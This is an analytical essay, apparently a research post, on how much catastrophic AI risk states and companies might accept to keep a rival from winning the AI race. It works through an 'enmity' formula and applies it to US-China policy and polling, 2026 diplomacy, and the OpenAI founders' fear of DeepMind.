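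Prices are mixed evidence on whether a lead in AI is permanent. A company that had won for good could charge far more than its costs, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 and costs $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08, according to Huxiu. In the spring, CAISI had found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, so followers evidently can't count on staying cheaper. But investors did not treat the race as over, since Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI.

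If customers can easily switch models, a company that falls behind may lose them within months, but it can win them back with a better model. Defeat is more likely to last where customers have built their software and records around one supplier. A company might also stay behind because it can no longer pay for the computing power to train its next model.

Market data would also not show the kind of win that Good's argument predicts, because a company that kept its best model for its own research could pull far ahead before its sales or prices changed.

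## How bad a rival's victory would be, compared with catastrophe

In the last example, a rival's decisive win was 80% as bad for a state as a catastrophe. If it were only 1% as bad, a state facing a perfectly safe rival would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe instead of an 80% chance. So even people who agree that a rival's win would be decisive can disagree enormously about how much risk is justified to prevent it.

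### What the loser would lose

A competitor may dread its rival's victory for several reasons. Its people might lose their freedom, worse values might guide the future, or the rival might build a less safe system. The competitor would also lose status or profit.

The formula already includes the rival's lower safety as q, so it does not belong in e. Lower safety is also the only one of these losses that a neutral bystander shares in full.

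Few real outsiders are that neutral. Someone in Brazil or Kenya may expect to live under the winner's influence and care a great deal whether the winner runs a police state. But only the difference between the two possible winners matters, so if both would bully Brazil equally, fear of subjection gives a Brazilian no reason to prefer either. An outsider shares the competitor's concern about values only if they agree on which values are worse. Only the competitor counts its lost status and profit as a loss, since the other side gains them.

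With some invented numbers and a rival's risk of q = 0.1, the parts might add up like this:

| | Competitor | Outsider who prefers one side | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjection | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Worse values | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lost status and profit | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **Enmity (e)** | **0.30** | **0.10** | **0** |
| **Tolerable risk (p\*)** | **0.37** | **0.19** | **0.10** |

If rushing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, only the competitor wants to rush. The outsider may prefer that the competitor win and still think rushing is not worth the risk.

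### The case that defeat would be terrible

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. Its main argument about freedom is that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work instead. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China's export of such tools to other autocrats. A government that no longer needed human enforcers might also be much harder to overthrow, because soldiers and police could no longer bring it down by refusing orders.

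The paper also predicts that AI will change the military balance quickly, with new abilities deployed within weeks. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure. As for values, Anthropic thinks the political systems where the best AI is built will shape the rules for using it everywhere.

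The evidence is stronger on how the party treats people it already governs than on what it would do to a defeated rival. In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, but China adopts AI faster and sells cheap systems around the world, which falls short of a decisive Chinese win. Anthropic would gain commercially from some of the policies it recommends, such as tighter controls on chip exports and action against companies that copy American models.

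Some of the paper's evidence concerns q instead of e. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but they measure disclosure and resistance to misuse. They are weak evidence of how likely a company is to lose control of its system.

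In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, Amodei said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States. He compared powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, all Nobel-level experts in every field. With a two-year lead, he thought, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. So even someone who greatly fears defeat may be willing to use a quarter of a lead for precautions.

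His case for staying ahead also depended on how likely he thought a catastrophe was. In the same interview he said that the arguments for danger worried him but were nowhere near good enough to make two competing superpowers pause, though truly compelling evidence might.

### The case that defeat is small beside extinction

Roussel and colleagues argue that a catastrophe can count as far worse than defeat because it would harm the whole world and nobody could undo it. Defeat usually hasn't harmed everyone or lasted forever. The winner's own people may do well, and many conquered countries have regained their independence.

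How bad subjection would be compared with extinction depends on how long it would last and how far ahead one looks. Suppose every year of a good future is worth the same, extinction destroys all of that value, and subjection destroys half of it for as long as it lasts. Then e is half the share of the future that people would spend in subjection.

| Subjection lasts | Future that counts | Enmity (e) |
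|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10,000 years | 0.005 |
| 100 years, with a 10% chance that it is permanent | 10,000 years | 0.055 |
| Permanently | 10,000 years | 0.5 |
| 100 years | 100 years | 0.5 |

Someone who cares about the distant future will therefore have low enmity only if they expect subjection to end. In the second row, nearly all of the loss comes from the 10% chance that it never ends. The argument about human enforcers is especially important here because it is a reason to think that an AI-powered tyranny could last. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both extinction and an inescapable dystopia as existential catastrophes.

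The last row describes a government that looks no further than the next century. Such a government considers extinction only twice as bad as subjection because it ignores everyone who would have lived later.

The argument from extinction also weakens if the catastrophe is milder than extinction. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could rebuild, and some people would reasonably think permanent tyranny worse. Estimates of AI risk often combine extinction with lesser disasters, but e is different for each.

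Distrust of one's own side also lowers enmity. AI could replace human enforcers in any country, and someone who fears that any winner would abuse its power has less reason to risk catastrophe to affect who wins. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own.

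### The bomb and the atmosphere

Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, described how he weighed defeat against extinction. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer told him about Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run a chance of ending humanity. Taken literally, this means that no risk was acceptable, so his e was 0.

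The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculations put the chance slightly below that. Hans Bethe, who had found the errors in Teller's calculations in 1942, rejected this story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, saying that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. Some recent press accounts have changed the figure to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

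If Compton did set this limit, and a German bomb carried no risk of its own, then p* equals e, so his enmity was 0.000003. He would have considered extinction about 330,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing is 50,000 times his limit.

This calculation assumes that Germany was certain to win if the Americans stopped and certain to lose if they continued. If stopping had raised the chance of a German victory by only one percentage point, the same limit would imply an enmity of 0.0003, which is 100 times larger but still tiny.

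Setting q to 0 is harder to defend. Physics determines whether a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, so a German bomb would have been just as likely to do so as an American one. If Germany was sure to test a bomb, stopping the American project would not have made anyone safer, and any enmity above zero would have justified carrying on. A limit makes sense only if the Germans might have failed or stopped as well, or if Compton thought it worse to cause the end of the world than to let someone else cause it. The formula does not include that last distinction, though it may matter a lot to the people who make such decisions.

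The test itself, in July 1945, is even weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept to avoid defeat. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, and by the time of the test the project's physicists thought ignition extremely unlikely.

Compton's remark shows that low enmity is compatible with a deep fear of losing. He helped build the bomb partly because he feared a Nazi victory, and he still ranked extinction as far worse. But he was one scientist recalling his views more than a decade later, and governments at war may have weighed the two outcomes differently.

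### What Americans choose when a survey names China

Opinion surveys offer more recent evidence, though their questions are about caution and speed, not defeat and extinction. A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 offered the clearest choice. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

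In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters more directly about the tradeoff between AI safety and staying ahead of China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority wanted stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them chose it than opposed it. Voters also cared about the competition, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 survey had supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down.

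Questions that mention slower progress without naming China get similar answers:

- Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.
- Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of voters in March 2025 wanted strict rules "even if it slows innovation". Another 20% wanted fewer rules, even at greater risk.
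- Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

Surveys that leave out the downsides of a policy are less informative. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The statement, as worded in the report, included no possible downside of waiting, and the respondents came from opt-in online panels.

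Americans also rate competing with China as less important than controlling AI when asked about each separately. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 adults in September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The figure was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

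Many Americans would be worried if China led in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how concerned they would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of these, 72% answered 6 or higher, and 38% answered 10. People who knew more about AI were no more or less worried, which RAND takes as a sign that the concern comes from general views of China and not from fears about AI in particular. If so, many respondents probably had no specific loss in mind.

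An older, undated poll by America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China becoming the world leader in AI weakened support for restrictions at home. Even then, only a minority wanted rapid development.

None of these results gives a value for e, because voters with very different values of e might give a pollster the same answer. A voter should prefer caution if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than e times the increase in the chance of a Chinese victory. Suppose caution made a Chinese victory 20 percentage points more likely. A voter with e = 0.3 would choose caution if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than six points, while a voter with e = 0.03 would choose it if it cut the risk by more than 0.6 points.

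Falling behind is a much smaller loss than a decisive defeat, and a voter who would let a rival take the lead might not accept being ruled by it. To measure enmity, a survey would have to specify the rival's victory, the catastrophe and the odds. For example, it could ask whether the United States should rush to build AI at a 5% risk of human extinction if China would otherwise safely win control of the world's most powerful AI.

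## How fear between the United States and China feeds itself

Governments judge what a rival would do with a victory largely by how it behaves now, and much of that behaviour is a response to what those governments do. If each side mistakes the other's precautions for threats, enmity can grow even though neither set out to harm the other.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. No higher authority protects states from each other, so each one arms for its own safety. Its neighbours cannot be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. Robert Jervis argued in the 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. Neighbours can see that fortresses are for defence, but if a state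 can protect itself only with tanks, they cannot tell whether it is planning an invasion.

### Whether AI meets Jervis's conditions

Jervis judged whether attacking is easier than defending by asking whether offensive forces cost less than the defences needed to stop them, and whether striking first gives an advantage.

Hacking is probably the clearest case in which attack is easier than defence. An attacker needs only one flaw in a piece of software, while a defender has to find them all and get everyone to install the fixes. But a defender can also use an AI model to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does, so a lot depends on who has the better model, and each country has a reason to want the lead purely for protection. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in November 2026 that American labs had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models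 used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could make the same argument about American models, but the two countries cannot both be ahead.

Anyone who expects the first powerful AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage believes that moving first has an enormous benefit. Fearon's reasons for thinking that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI suggest that the benefit is much smaller. But even if Fearon is right, the dilemma can be severe if leaders believe otherwise.

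AI better fits the other condition, that defensive capabilities are hard to tell from offensive ones. The same chips can train a model that reads hospital scans and one that picks targets for missiles, and a model that finds software flaws to fix them can also find them to exploit them. AI has no obvious equivalent of the fortress, which is plainly defensive. Export controls are a little different, because everyone can see whom they are aimed at, but the targeted country cannot tell whether the other wants to keep it from becoming dangerous or from growing at all.

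### How a precaution raises enmity

Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival wants to dominate it and a 70% chance that the rival is only afraid. On the enmity scale, the state rates a win by a domineering rival at 0.6 and a win by a frightened one at 0.1. Its enmity is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25.

The rival now announces a huge national AI programme. A domineering rival would do this nine times out of ten. What the state should conclude depends on how often it thinks a frightened rival would do the same:

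| Chance that a frightened rival would do it | Belief that the rival wants to dominate | Enmity (e) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 39% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 79% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the state has overlooked how threatening it looks from outside. Jervis thought this mistake was common. Leaders who know they mean no harm tend to assume the other side knows it too, so they see its precautions as aggression. Against a perfectly safe rival, this state would now accept a 50% chance of catastrophe, twice as much as before. If the state starts its own programme, the rival may make the same mistake about it.

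Some of the fear would exist even if neither country misjudged the other. An AI programme makes a rival more capable, which could make its victory more harmful, whatever kind of rival it is.

The sums also show that the idea of a spiral misleads when the rival wants to dominate, because reassuring it then achieves little and may encourage it. Jervis contrasted the spiral with cases like this, where firmness works better than concessions. People who want the United States to reassure China and people who want it to race often disagree mainly about the 30%.

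### One turn of the spiral

In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this plan gave rise to American fears of losing an AI race. A US government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that China's progress should concern all Americans and called for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Part of the motive, according to Transformer, was the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently.

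American officials could regard the controls as protection, but to China they meant that the country already in the lead was cutting off its supplies. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators now mostly agreed that further curbs would only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own.

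Other Chinese responses alarmed Washington more. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the chip restrictions again, and the new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power.

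Each of these steps could raise enmity on the other side. If China cannot buy the best chips today, its leaders may expect a victorious United States to shut it out of AI's benefits as well. American officials who see their companies' work being stolen may expect a victorious China to respect few limits.

But the order of events does not prove that fear caused them. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that China is determined not to depend on foreign technology and would develop its own chips even if it could buy American ones. If so, the controls sped up a policy that already existed.

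Fear can also spiral through politics inside each country. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai at the time. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it is plausible that hostile language from one country weakens people in the other who favour restraint.

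By September 2026, the distrust extended to calls for restraint. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

### How Washington came to talk of a race

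American companies found the fear of China useful from early on. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data and warned that restricting American work on facial recognition and similar technologies would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

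Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch. In its comments on the government's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data.

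The goal of beating China in AI has been used to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict chip controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology and favoured selling chips to China. The goal does little to settle which policy is right, but it makes it easier to win support for either. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks said of Washington.

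Transformer's evidence shows what companies said and how they stood to gain. It is weaker evidence that lobbying created the fear because, as Transformer acknowledges, China's 2017 plan was real and some of the people involved sincerely believed in the danger. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported two of the think tanks that, by its account, shaped Biden's policy.

Opponents of safety rules use the argument most directly. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill requiring companies to test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States would lose the race without it. Congress did not enact the ban.

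In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. This view implies that losing to the rival is so bad, or catastrophe so unlikely, that almost no precaution is worth a delay. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, finds that the governments of both the United States and China use the race as a reason to regulate less, and argues that this leaves both countries more exposed.

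### Whether China is racing to general AI

China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries can use at once.

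China's AI spending also gives little sign of a race to AGI. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai's models, has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government has not moved to concentrate the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks the Communist Party treats AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing too, but towards efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

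Others read the evidence differently. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and then race for it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University, argue that the Chinese state supports other routes to general AI, such as systems modelled on the brain. If they are right, low spending on large language models is weak evidence about China's ambitions. Several leading Chinese scientists think general AI will need a body and experience of the physical world. One of them, Zhu Songchun, runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI.

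China may be spending little because it does not want to race, or because it lacks the chips to do so. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. The chip explanation would no longer apply if China solved its shortage, which Alexander expects to take until the 2030s.

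Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying one or two years behind the best American models and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner. He infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, that lag would terrify them. The published plans fit this account best, though a secret project remains possible.

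China's aims matter most for judging whether it will launch no matter what the United States does. In Tan's model, a shared catastrophe stops deterring a racer only if the rival is almost certain to launch. If China is following the American lead, an American pause might slow China too, at least for a while. China's aims bear less directly on enmity, because an American who is sure that China is not racing today may still think a Chinese victory would be terrible.

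A race could also create the threat that was supposed to justify it. If Chinese leaders see AI as something like electricity, American talk of permanent dominance gives them a reason to start seeing it as a weapon.

### What safety rules would cost the American lead

Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules. The main American bills of 2025 asked large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons. Alexander put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the likely cost of training a model like GPT-6.

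People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs instead. Alexander added another 1% for the rules that safety advocates were expected to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With ten times China's computing power, the United States could then train models about 9.8 times as large as China's, instead of ten times.

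Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. If each proportional increase in computing power buys the same amount of time, the cost can be expressed as a delay:

| Change | Advantage in computing power left | Time lost from the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten sets of rules add 10% each | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |
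| Chip sales to China cut the advantage to double | 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

The third row is based on an objection Alexander raises, that the estimate might be ten times too low and there might be ten such rules, which would make the cost serious. The last row uses a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of what large-scale chip sales would do. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also wanted to sell China chips. One would expect someone whose main concern was the American lead to worry about the chips first.

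The estimate is rough. It rests partly on private conversations, and Alexander supports AI safety. It also applies poorly to some rules. A compulsory 90-day wait would delay a model's release by 90 days however rich the company was. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months, and 90 days is more than two-fifths of that. The company might still use the model for its own research during the wait, and the United States would then lose less of its lead in research than in products.

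Some rules might even extend the lead. California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and better security would keep out Chinese spies. Chips that report their location would make chip smuggling harder. Abiri argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation. One review Abiri cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is mildly reassuring, but the firms studied were not competing for a lead that might be decisive.

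Abiri also says a lead gained through deregulation would not last, because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Unpublished tests have since shown a wider gap. Even if the 2% figure were right, it would support both sides of the argument. A lead that disappears within months is worth less sacrifice, but a short delay is more likely to let such a close rival move into first place.

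Enmity matters less to the decision when the delay is shorter. Suppose a six-day delay makes a Chinese victory 0.1 percentage points more likely. Even someone with e = 1, who dreads that victory as much as a catastrophe, should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 points. Fear of China is therefore a weak objection, at any plausible level of enmity, to rules that cause as little delay as those Alexander describes.

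### The talks of 2026

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

Less than two weeks later, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House text describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", or super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. It also says that the next exchange will take place by November and that there will be a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government's text is almost identical, except that it uses "AI" throughout and says the next exchange will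 be "in November". Neither text commits either government to slowing down or limiting anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House does not say what would count as an incident.

This agreement is weak evidence of low enmity, because even bitter rivals gain from a channel that helps prevent a shared disaster. It does suggest that each government's enmity, e, is below 1, because a state with e above 1 would rather its rival's project ended in catastrophe than succeeded safely, and so would have no reason to help the rival avoid accidents. The two governments also plan to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This would lower the rival's risk, q, and so weaken one reason to rush.

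The day after the White House published its text, Trump rejected closer cooperation with China on AI. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI. Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

In the 2013 model, a large lead allows whoever is ahead to be more careful, but Trump treated the US lead as a reason to keep going. This could reflect high enmity, but he also compared warnings about AI to hoaxes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will race at almost any level of enmity, so his refusal to slow down may reflect how he judges the danger more than how much he would mind losing.

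Xi has sounded more cautious. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, along with farm products and energy. Xi's caution is not good evidence of low enmity either. The country that is behind has the most to gain if both slow down, so a Chinese leader who badly wanted to win might also call for caution.

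Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement, and Bessent described no way of checking compliance. The agreement would make an accidental war less likely if both sides kept to it. But Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American labs still had to keep their lead.

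What the two governments give up to weaken each other or protect themselves is probably a better guide to their enmity than what they say at summits. The new chip restrictions, which came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, reduce American companies' sales. China is ordering few H200s, although the chips would help its developers now, so that it won't have to rely on the United States later. These choices suggest that enmity is well above zero, but they don't show how high it is, because fear, ambition and ordinary industrial policy could all explain them.

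## Why AI companies fear each other's success

A company can lose most of its business to a successful rival, though it doesn't usually have to fear conquest, as a government does. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn by investing in research minus the profit it would earn without investing. That difference depends heavily on whether somebody else will make the invention if the firm doesn't.

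### The competitive threat

Suppose a firm will earn 100 if it makes an invention, 90 if nobody does and 40 if its rival does. Inventing is worth only 10 to the firm when the rival is doing no research, but 60 when the rival is about to succeed. *Strategic R&D Policy* (Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph, 1989) calls the first gain the profit incentive and the second the competitive threat. It argues that their relative size explains much of how a patent race turns out, whether between firms or countries.

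If a catastrophe would leave the firm with nothing, these profits give it an enmity of 0.6. It would accept up to a 60% chance of catastrophe to beat a perfectly safe rival, but only a 10% chance if no rival were working on the invention.

An established firm can have more to lose from a newcomer's success than the newcomer has to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but would earn only 40 if a newcomer patented an invention and entered the market, where the newcomer would earn 35. The monopolist would pay up to 60 to patent the invention first, and the newcomer no more than 35, because the two firms would earn less in competition (75 together) than the monopolist earns alone. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery concluded in 1982 that such a monopolist will take out patents to keep newcomers out.

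Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, points out that Gilbert and Newbery assumed research produces inventions with certainty. If the newcomer might fail, the monopolist has less reason to hurry, since it could spend heavily and raise its profit by only 10. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, adds that their result also requires that firms cannot sell patents. If they can, a newcomer that is better at research wins the race and could then sell the patent to the monopolist, for between 35 and 60 in this example.

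An AI company that loses a race could likewise buy access to the winner's system, but only if the winner wants to sell. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan contrasts ordinary patent races, where the first firm gains market share, with a race to AGI that leaves the loser with almost nothing. If the firm in the example would earn 0 after its rival's win, the competitive threat would rise from 60 to 100 and the profit incentive would stay at 10. Its enmity would be 1, because a firm that counts only profit values bankruptcy and the end of the world equally, at 0.

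### Paying to keep something from one rival

After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. Neither the United States nor Russia needed such old weapons, but both worried that the missiles would spread to other countries and paid Ukraine to get rid of them. In 1994 the United States gave Ukraine $350 million to dismantle weapons and another $350 million in economic aid, while Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti built a model of auctions around this case in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

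Each bidder in the model has a value for the good and a separate loss for each other bidder who might get it. The firm in the earlier example gains 10 over today's profit if it owns the invention and loses 50 if its rival does, so it will bid up to 60. If it would lose only 5 when a third company owns the invention, it will bid no more than 15 to beat that company. It would pay up to 45 to have the third company win instead of the rival, even though it would get nothing itself. Buyers cannot "escape to the moon", so the firm still loses 50 if it refuses to bid and its rival wins.

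With two such firms, the seller earns most by selling to neither. A sale would bring in 60. But the seller can also tell each firm that its rival will get the invention unless it pays. Each firm will pay up to 50 to prevent that outcome, which Jehiel and colleagues call its "worst fear", so the seller collects 100 and keeps the invention.

No seller can withhold AGI in this way, because the companies are building it themselves. A company that fears a rival's success can try to build AGI first, help someone it trusts more, or persuade everyone to stop.

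### The founders' fear of DeepMind

The losses in these models could all be lost profits, but the emails that came out of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show a different fear. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit with Sam Altman and others in 2015. He later sued over its turn towards profit, and the case went to trial in 2026. The forum post *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails.

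In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

Musk testified that his fear came from talking to Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as AI survived, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk wanted OpenAI to be the opposite of Google.

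Others feared Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything. After they came out, Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to Hassabis at DeepMind, called most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" and described its staff as "simply scientists" (The Decoder, 2024). Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) likewise describes Hassabis as more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

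### Distrust between the founders

The same fear soon divided OpenAI. In 2017 its founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, so they did not want a structure that would let Musk do the same. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes later.

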